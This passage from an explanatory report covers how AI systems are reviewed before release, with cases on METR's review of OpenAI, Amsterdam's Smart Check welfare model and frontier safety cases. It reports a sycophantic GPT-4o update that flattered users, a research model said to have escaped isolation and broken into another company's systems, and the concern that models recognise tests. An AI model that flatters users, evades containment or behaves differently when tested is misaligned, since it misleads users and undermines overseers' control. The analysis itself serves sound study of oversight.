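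| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. Its count probably differs from METR's because of a request for clear criteria for rating a model's capability as "High", the level at which OpenAI considers it a serious risk. OpenAI lists this request as done, but METR calls it partly addressed because OpenAI mentioned internal thresholds fixed in advance without revealing them.

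The reviewers improved the tests. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA because much depended on it. An earlier version turned out to overestimate what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and tested every model again. OpenAI also added training data closer to the test, in which the model had to find errors in laboratory procedures.

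OpenAI rejected a proposal to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria. The reason given for dropping it was that the test covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information. That seems right, since removing the one test that models were failing would have made the assessment easier to misread.

The reviewers had little say over larger decisions. OpenAI accepted only proposals that it could carry out in 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the model was a good idea. METR could help improve the measurement, but it never saw the pass mark. METR's account also needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

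The changes also didn't alter OpenAI's conclusion that the retrained model fell short of "High". That could mean the original work was sound or that the reviewers lacked the time to find its worst faults. Such reviews have since become more thorough. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which assessors from METR and three other organisations work inside the company.

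### "It felt slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

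OpenAI had released the update to all users by 25 April. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The users' approval was part of the problem, since people tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI had also started using their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it believes probably made the flattery worse. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. The company admitted that it had made the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence for them is qualitative.

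The testers were experienced model designers on OpenAI's own staff, so we can't infer much from this case about doctors or social workers. They also hadn't identified the problem, since some were more worried about the model's tone and nobody flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. If testers feel that something is off before every release, their doubts can't help anyone decide which releases to stop. A company could find out whether testers' doubts predict problems by asking them to write down a specific worry and a probability before each launch, then checking how often they were right.

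Still, a vague warning is a good reason to spend two more days looking. OpenAI could have had testers read a few hundred replies to people who were angry or making a rash decision. That would have taken very little effort, and it might have turned "slightly off" into something OpenAI could measure.

### Advice that nobody has to take

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board with experts in policing, law and technology. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools. The board publicly criticized the plan, and Axon paused the project within days. Nine of the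 board's 12 members resigned.

The board's advice to Axon in 2019 was worth following, but in 2022 the board could not make the company wait. Its members' public objections seem to have had more effect than their vote, but they could apply that kind of pressure only once.

Confidentiality terms can keep experts out of a review. When England cancelled school exams in 2020 because of Covid-19, the regulator, Ofqual, built an algorithm that standardised teachers' predicted grades and relied heavily on each school's past results. In April the Royal Statistical Society offered two distinguished statisticians for Ofqual's advisory group, and voiced concern that most of the group had worked for the government or for exam organisations. Ofqual was willing to include them, but the Society declined because it said the confidentiality terms could have limited what they said in public for years.

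In August nearly 40% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had predicted. A-levels largely determine who gets into university, and after four days of protest the government went back to the teachers' grades. Two more statisticians might have pressed harder about small classes, where Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' generous predictions, and this favoured private schools. But they could not have changed ministers' instruction to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Any method consistent with that instruction would have had to lower many predictions, and some able pupils at schools with poor past results would have lost out.

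When OpenAI set up a panel of psychologists and other researchers to advise on users' mental health, it wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." Panel members had already helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message that tells parents their child may be in distress.

A proposed "adult mode" for erotic conversations was a harder test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the council opposed it unanimously and that one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-estimation system had also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million minors access.

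OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. It is unclear how much the council influenced the decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) credits advisers along with staff and investors, while heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. Android Authority adds that OpenAI wants to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before it decides, which is the kind of delay a cautious adviser would request.

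### Do reviews with experts come out better?

Hardly anyone has directly tested what domain experts change in a review. There seems to be no published trial comparing how many faults teams find in the same AI system with and without domain experts. Neither the gpt-oss review nor OpenAI's work with clinicians had a comparison group.

A few studies indirectly address what domain experts change in a review. In 2024 Annalisa Szymanski and colleagues compared experts with a language model acting as judge, and the two preferred the same answer 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Replacing the experts would therefore have changed about a third of the verdicts, though the study can't show whose were better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect on disagreement when physicians graded cases in their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases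 that physician graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. The choice of experts can also matter as much as whether a developer consults any. In the Nigerian clinics that Abaluck and colleagues studied, academic physicians saw a clear improvement from the model's advice, while physicians who had examined the patients saw almost none.

Researchers could run the missing trial with fault seeding, randomly assigning a doctor to half of the review teams. The other teams should get an extra engineer, because otherwise the doctor's advantage might come from simply having one more reviewer.

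Without such trials, the objections to expert review are hard to settle. One is that experts share blind spots. If every doctor on a panel had learned to recognise heart attacks mainly from men's symptoms, they might all approve the same bad advice to a woman, and their kappa, which measures agreement rather than accuracy, would be perfect. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study all trained in the United States, and even they disagreed, so panels from several countries would probably agree less and notice more.

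Grading takes a lot of expert time, which is a fair objection to it. At two minutes each, HealthBench's 60,896 judgements would take about 2,000 hours. Developers can reduce this by having experts grade a sample and a language model grade the rest. Bentley and colleagues found that a model using the clinicians' form had an agreement of 0.81 with their consensus, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other. But a model that learns to imitate the experts will repeat any mistakes they share. The other roles take much less time. The gpt-oss reviewers improved an important test after reading a draft and attending an hour's meeting.

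Developers can also pick experts who are likely to agree with them, although the council OpenAI chose for itself still objected unanimously. To reduce this risk, a developer could let a professional body nominate some of the reviewers, as the Royal Statistical Society tried to do, and agree beforehand to publish any dissent.

The most serious worry for the future is that models may know more than the people grading their answers. A grader who knows less than the model may mark a correct but surprising answer as wrong, or pass a confident mistake. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, every model, including the freely downloadable ones, scored above the expert average of 40% on questions about faults in virology experiments, and models have improved greatly since then.

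When a laboratory result or a later diagnosis can settle a question, testers should use it instead of an expert's opinion. Many questions can't be settled this way, such as how many needless ambulance calls are worth accepting to avoid one missed heart attack. A cardiologist may be less accurate than the chatbot on rare heart conditions and still be one of the right people to ask.

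## What affected people change in a review

Patients have a stake in how many needless ambulance calls are worth accepting, because they wait when every ambulance is out.

Developers sometimes confuse affected people with users. When a benefits office scores applications for fraud, the caseworker is the user and the applicant is the affected person, who usually doesn't see the score. A developer that has interviewed only caseworkers hasn't heard from applicants, whose rent may depend on the score. A lawyer who has defended claimants for 20 years is a domain expert. One person can have more than one of these roles. For example, a patient who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain is both a user and an affected person.

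Affected people could change the result of a review by naming a hazard that nobody had listed, asking for a different measure or pass mark, judging the same output differently from other reviewers, or refusing the project altogether. How much they can change depends largely on how much power they have.

### From being informed to holding a veto

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens over a plan. Arnstein's examples came from US programmes for poor neighbourhoods, but the ranking also fits a fraud-scoring model:

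| Rung | What a benefits office might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Put claimants on a committee and use their names to promote the model |
| 2. Therapy | Send claimants who complain to a class on filling in forms |
| 3. Informing | Explain the model in a letter after buying it |
| 4. Consultation | Survey claimants, with no promise to act on the answers |
| 5. Placation | Give claimants a few seats on a board that officials control |
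| 6. Partnership | Negotiate the pass marks with claimants |
| 7. Delegated power | Give claimants most of the votes, or a veto over release |
| 8. Citizen control | Let a claimants' organisation run the project |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of the ladder "non-participation" and the next three "tokenism". Only the top three give citizens real power. The ladder is deliberately simple, and Arnstein conceded there might be 150 rungs in practice.

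Consultation can mislead even when officials mean well. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. According to Arnstein, most of the mothers didn't know what else was possible and assumed they might get something if they asked for little. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was an option. A benefits office would make the same mistake if it asked claimants which variables a fraud model should use without telling them that the money for the model could pay for more caseworkers instead.

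Consultation sometimes changes a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of the education programme.

Most AI projects that describe themselves as participatory go no further than consultation. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) sorted participation into four modes: consulting people, including them, collaborating with them and letting them own the project. They examined 80 research papers and interviewed 12 people who had worked on the projects. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example its inputs or the threshold for a decision.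 Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 projects that asked for people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once, and one interviewee said that by "participatory" they meant two hours.

None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If claimants had persuaded an office to hire caseworkers instead, there would have been no AI system to write about. But interviewees also said that their discussions with participants were often limited to how to deploy a system, not whether to deploy it.

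### Hazards that the experts did not list

Experts can test only for problems they think of. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people without technical training to look for other problems. Participants used a tool called IndieLabel to examine Perspective API, which Stanford HAI describes as a widely used content-moderation algorithm. Perspective scores how toxic a piece of text is. A participant rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how that person would rate many more. The participant then looks for kinds of comment where those predictions differ from Perspective's scores.

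Seventeen people tried the tool. They found problems that professional audits had already reported, and others that had received little attention. Perspective gave low scores to veiled hatred with no obvious slur, and high scores to slurs that minorities had reclaimed. The study is good evidence that lay people can find such problems, but it doesn't show that they find more than experts would, because it had no comparison group of experts with the same tool and the same amount of time.

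Members of the public also find faults without being asked. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) examines 15 cases in which users detected or investigated harmful behaviour in systems such as image search, translation and credit scoring. It also covers image cropping, where Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's automatic tool seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for bias before release and found none, but its later analysis found a small preference for white people and a larger one for women. The 15 cases can't show how often users miss faults, since nobody would have written about the ones they missed. Users also found these faults after release, when the harm had already begun.

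Researchers can ask people to list hazards before anyone builds a system. In 2024 Jimin Mun and colleagues asked 295 lay people to imagine uses of AI and how those uses could go wrong. They named harms, such as a loss of trust in institutions, that complemented those on experts' lists.

Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to judge the same 71 scenarios. The public saw more risk and less benefit than the experts did, which suggests that the two groups would choose different pass marks. The survey doesn't show that the public would think of hazards that experts had missed, because the researchers wrote the scenarios.

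Public red teaming lets anyone search for faults. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that developers' own red teams may lack diversity and tend to use the developer's categories of harm instead of ones that users might name. They describe three exercises from 2024. In the first, part of NIST's ARIA pilot, 457 people enrolled to attack a meal planner, a trip planner and a television guide. The 30 highest scorers formed the pool for the second exercise, on office software. In the third, held with the Singapore government, participants looked for bias across nine countries and several languages.

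The Singapore exercise is the most relevant to affected people, because someone who grew up with a stereotype is more likely to recognise it in their own language. Any adult living in the United States could join the first exercise, including affected people, but the organisers specifically invited people with varied expertise, from software engineering to law and ethics. Picking the top 30 scorers for the second exercise makes sense for finding security holes, but it selects for skill at attacking a model, which a benefits claimant may not have. Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many of the faults an in-house team would have missed.

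### When 60% of the people insulted are outvoted

Developers often pay people to rate a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe, then treat the majority's answer as correct. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected data to show what this can hide in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced as far as possible by age and ethnicity, to rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 raters for careless work, they had 104 ratings of each conversation, while most such projects have three to five. A safety specialist also rated each one.

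Latino raters agreed with one another most on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters did on two simpler measures. Dividing the sample into four ethnic groups and three age groups leaves only about nine raters for each combination. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work by Nitesh Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments differently from raters in neither group.

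STAR, a method that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses such differences deliberately. Red teamers receive instructions on which rule to try to make the model break and which group to target. A person from that group and a person outside it then rate the conversation, and a third person arbitrates if they disagree substantially. Weidinger and colleagues found that matching raters to the targeted group made the ratings more sensitive to harm.

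A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose 100 people rate a chatbot's replies, some of which contain a subtle insult to a minority. The 90 raters from outside the minority flag such a reply 5% of the time, and the ten from inside it do so 60% of the time. The pooled rate is

(90 × 5% + 10 × 60%) / 100 = 10.5%

The reply passes under a majority rule, although most of the people it insults would have flagged it. Recruiting 1,000 raters in the same proportions would still give 10.5%. A random draw of five raters from the 100 has a 58% chance of including no one from the minority.

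The developer should report the minority's rate separately and recruit more of its members. Six flags from ten raters give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 83%, while 60 flags from 100 raters narrow it to about 50% to 69%.

Blocking every reply that a majority of any group flags would remove too many harmless ones. Suppose each person flags 20% of harmless replies. In a group of ten, six or more people would flag the same harmless reply by chance only about 0.6% of the time, but with 12 such groups, a majority of at least one group would flag about 7% of harmless replies. A group's objection is therefore a good reason to reread the reply and ask the group's members what they saw in it.

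### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave welfare recipients a say in an AI system and then overruled them. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing debt, since people who are overpaid must repay the excess. The city also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which officials using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud.

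Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of an MIT Technology Review story, gives the fullest history. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender and nationality. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. A high score sent the application to an investigator, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. An investigation could delay payments, and by the city's own figures more than half of them found nothing wrong.

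In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefits recipients, advocates and others who advised on welfare policy. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's own research site, lists three objections: that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

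The city removed age and some other variables. After two more meetings, the council still wanted the project stopped. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, with approval from its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte.

### The bias tests

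The developers ran the model on nearly a year of recent applications and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how the verdict on the first model depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
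| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first two measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. The measures conflict partly because about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. When those rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't treat both groups equally on every measure. The rates may also be biased, since they depend on investigators' judgement.

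City officials chose the first measure because they wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, a non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. An honest applicant might have chosen the second measure, which is closer to what they would want to know and shows a difference of 70%.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else, and did the opposite for the remaining cases. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But it widened the gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not examined.

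In its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register, written before the pilot, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking out cases to investigate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights specialist who advised the city, disagreed with the whole approach. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

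### The pilot and the end of the project

During the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it increased the number of investigations but hardly improved the chance that an investigation would find a problem. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

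Open Research Amsterdam gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published its code and the figures behind its findings, while the city's summary has no figures. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model had fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city had no current caseworker results to compare it with.

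"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias result. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 1,600 applicants, roughly the first version's rate, and half the applicants were women, a 22% difference would mean that about 132 women and 108 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly one time in ten. But the city had to be able to say that the model did not discriminate, and it could not say so with this result.

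The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. De Zwart formally advised the city to stop. In November 2023 the official responsible for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

By then the Participation Council no longer existed. Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records that the city abolished it in January 2024, after an evaluation found that the system wasn't working properly. The notice doesn't mention Smart Check. Until it had a new system, the city planned to consult organisations that represent benefits recipients.

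### What the council saw

The council expected discrimination in general, a reasonable guess given the history of such systems, but it did not predict the pilot's results. Nothing in the accounts of its meetings suggests that it expected the model to treat women or Dutch applicants worse than others.

More importantly, the council questioned whether the city should score every applicant at all in order to find a small number of bad applications. No bias test could have settled that question. The developers tested whether wrongful investigations affected different groups equally, so a model that wrongly flagged 15% of every group would have passed. The council's members were also well placed to judge how a wrongful investigation would harm someone who is waiting for rent money.

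Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the council's 3% figure probably understates how many problems there were to find. The city could have answered the objection by setting a pass mark in advance, such as a maximum number of honest people investigated for each person saved from debt. Testers could then have measured whether the system was "disproportionate". This would not have satisfied members who thought the city had no right to profile applicants, whatever the numbers.

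De Zwart made a similar objection, so a panel of claimants wasn't the only possible source of it. But he first saw the plan in February 2023, 11 months after the council's letter. If the city had settled the question in March 2022, it could have avoided a pilot on real applicants and much of the expense.

The end of the project only partly vindicates the council. Groot Wassink stopped it because the city couldn't rule out discrimination, not because scoring people was disproportionate. The city then went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because refusing a biased model doesn't help the people whom biased caseworkers investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, replied that the council had always called the existing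 system discriminatory.

### Evidence from environmental policy and clinical trials

No published trial seems to have compared reviews of the same AI system with and without affected people. Other fields have studied participation for longer, but their results may not carry over to AI.

In 2002 Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford published an analysis of 239 cases of public participation in US environmental decisions. In most cases with enough information to judge, participants had improved the decision or contributed new facts and ideas. More intensive kinds of participation, such as negotiating towards agreement, tended to do better than public hearings. But the researchers relied on case studies written by other people, who may be more likely to write about successful projects. Officials may also choose intensive methods for problems that are easier to solve.

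The US National Research Council reviewed the wider evidence in 2008 and concluded that when officials run participation well, it improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions and helps people trust each other. Badly run participation can make matters worse. The condition that officials run participation well makes the conclusion hard to disprove, but the report ties that condition to specific practices, such as involving people early and being clear about how officials will use their contributions.

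The best numbers come from medicine, though they concern a narrower outcome, recruitment to clinical trials. Joanna Crocker and colleagues combined studies in 2018 and found that involving patients or the public in a trial's design multiplied the odds that someone would enrol by 1.16 on average (95% interval 1.01 to 1.34). If 20% of the people a trial invites would normally join, that raises the figure to about 22.5%. The effect seemed much larger when the people involved had lived with the condition, but that comparison was exploratory. Some projects made other changes at the same time, which may account for part of the gain.

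Affected people may help find faults in an AI system in much the same way that patients help improve recruitment to studies, although these are different outcomes. Patients can tell researchers that a leaflet is frightening or that nobody with a job can attend a clinic at 11 a.m., and claimants could notice similar problems in a benefits office's letters.

### Who speaks for 35,000 people?

Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients, and 15 people can't represent them all. Some members of the council weren't recipients. A city would need a large random sample to estimate how many claimants support a model. These limits matter less when the panel's purpose is to find hazards, because that requires people with different experiences, and one person who describes a real problem is enough. Random selection is a poor way to choose a small panel for this. If a problem affects 5% of claimants,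 15 people drawn at random have a 46% chance of including nobody who has it. It is better to invite a parent, a migrant, someone with a disability and someone the city has wrongly investigated.

Delgado and colleagues note that some researchers already use language models to simulate users' views. The British medical trial is a warning against this, since its simulated patients were a poor guide to how the human participants did.

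Another criticism is that officials can use participation to make their decisions look supported. Arnstein described residents who endorsed a plan for a new service centre without learning that the centre would only refer them to the same old agencies. A benefits office can similarly advertise that it consulted claimants without mentioning that they objected. Amsterdam did better, because it changed the variables and openly recorded the council's advice to stop. Under its guidelines, also on Open Research Amsterdam, decisions may go against what citizens want, but staff should explain their choices honestly.

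An explanation is still weaker than a veto. Giving 15 unelected people a permanent veto over public policy would be hard to justify, but a city could let a panel's objection delay a pilot until elected politicians have voted on the pilot. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had asked for it to stop.

Participation takes time from people who may have little to spare. One woman in Arnstein's article complained that surveys changed nothing, while "my washing doesn't get done that day". Delgado and colleagues quote a developer who worried that full participation would leave people without "a life to live". That is a reason to ask for less of people's time, to pay them for it, and to skip the exercise if nothing can change. Paying fifteen people €50 an hour for 20 hours each would cost €15,000, less than 3% of what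 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

People can say that an investigation delayed their rent without understanding how a model was trained. Many developers still doubt that lay people know enough to help, and some questions do require technical knowledge. In Providence, Rhode Island, planners proposed four playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the Black part, although the two parts had equal populations. When residents objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land costs, and the residents gave in. Federal observers could see that fairer options existed. The residents needed their own technical adviser, and a city could pay for one when it asks claimants about an algorithm.

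Experience can also mislead people. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) cites research in which people's own experiences determined which biases they noticed, and some relied on second-hand stories. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) points out that experts' audits can fail too, when the experts lack the cultural knowledge or lived experience to know where to look. Testers should treat a suspicion from either group as a hazard to investigate, then collect data on it.

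De Koning thought the Participation Council would never have supported Smart Check because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right that no evidence would have persuaded every member. But the members' fear came from things that had happened to people like them, and the city shared some of it. The city tested so carefully partly to avoid another scandal.

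The hardest problem is that affected people disagree. Correcting Smart Check for migrants made it less fair to parents, and a panel that included both groups would have had to argue about it. Averaging their votes would favour whichever group had more seats. Testers can calculate how each version of the model would affect each group and show the panel the results, but those results don't settle which group should bear the extra investigations. Elected politicians are better placed than data scientists to make that choice, because they have to defend it in public.

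## The decision to release

A hospital manager, a company executive or a regulator usually decides whether to release a system, and elected politicians rarely do. Whoever decides has to read the test results and weigh different kinds of evidence together. A silent trial produces a percentage, a red team produces a list of faults, and a panel of claimants may object to the whole project.

The decision to release can be based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In August 2024, AISI announced research to sketch safety cases for AI models more advanced than any that existed then.

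### A safety case for the sepsis alarm

Suppose a hospital wants to support this top claim: the alarm is safe enough for nurses on its general adult wards to use alongside their usual checks. The case might rest on four sub-claims, with these invented results as evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The alarm warns staff of most sepsis cases in time | In a silent trial, it flagged 160 of 200 cases before treatment, and the pass mark was 150 |
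| Nurses act on the alerts | In a pilot, a nurse arrived within 15 minutes of nine alerts in ten |
| False alarms do not harm other patients | Pain relief was no later on the pilot wards than before |
| Staff will notice if the alarm stops working | Engineers cut the data feed 20 times, and staff got a warning within five minutes each time |

The top claim depends on all four supporting claims. If the hospital is 95% sure of each, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the argument as a whole is less certain than any one of those claims.

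A critic then asks whether the alarm, like the Epic model, is only reacting to what doctors have already done. Of the 160 alerts, 90 came after a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so the alarm gave staff new information in only 70 of 200 cases, or 35%. The figure of 160 is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim that the alarm warns staff in time, so the top claim fails too. People who write safety cases call a doubt like this a defeater.

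It helps to write possible defeaters into the case, and the evidence that would settle each one. For example, nurses may respond more slowly than they did in the pilot, when a senior clinician was watching. The hospital can check this in the handset logs a month later.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure on a larger scale. Its argument about misaligned models has eight numbered claims. One is that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and it is supported by four sub-claims, which draw on earlier models, training experiments, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Unlike in the hospital's case, the conclusion could still hold if one sub-claim failed. But a single problem could weaken several of them together. One such problem, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often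 than Anthropic believes.

### Support for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually want the system released, so they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. They had left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe.

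The same habit can affect a survey. Anthropic followed up only with the five employees who had given worrying answers, so it was less likely to discover answers that were wrongly reassuring.

One remedy is to assign critics to refute the case for release. They need access to the evidence, time to use it, and direct contact with the person who decides. Those who made the case should have to answer each objection in writing. But a critic who is only playing a role may not be enough. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to argue the opposite view. The real dissenters prompted more original thinking. A hospital should therefore choose a nurse who doubts the alarm over a manager who has been assigned to object.

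Outsiders can fill this role too. OpenAI has set rules for the assessors it began to embed in November 2026, including rules on how to resolve disputes, how to disclose conflicts of interest and when assessors may publish. Anthropic's August report also includes a review by its own model, Claude. Such a review takes few resources and may catch gaps in the argument, but a report on whether Claude models can be trusted also needs other critics.

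### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict than an aircraft's. By November the company had introduced safety cases, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out how a model moves from research to staff use to public release.

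The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the stages in detail. A model must pass a safety review before each move between stages, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
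| Public release | Individuals and organisations | The model's alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

Before its staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security limits, and replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves. Before public release, the company runs more attacks, looks again at warnings from the staff stage, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

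The review before staff use is probably the most valuable addition. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, although OpenAI had no plan to release it. A review only before public release would have come too late. Staff use also works as a pilot, but a narrow one, because OpenAI's employees can learn how a model behaves with their source code but little about how it answers a frightened person with chest pain.

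OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bars the company from deploying a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why and lists the foreseeable conditions that would undo that reasoning, which are in effect its defeaters. The company has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

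The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. If a chatbot's advice led one person a week to stay home with a heart attack and die, the harm would probably fall outside this definition, even though more than 50 people would die in a year.

### How other developers decide

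Nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, have policies with capability thresholds, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Most of the other developers leave more to judgement. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a threshold.

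Reaching a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at "Critical", the company's highest level for cybersecurity, for which OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible policy, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied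 on in making important decisions. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would not make the world safer, but outsiders get little assurance from a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

### Who can stop a release, and who has

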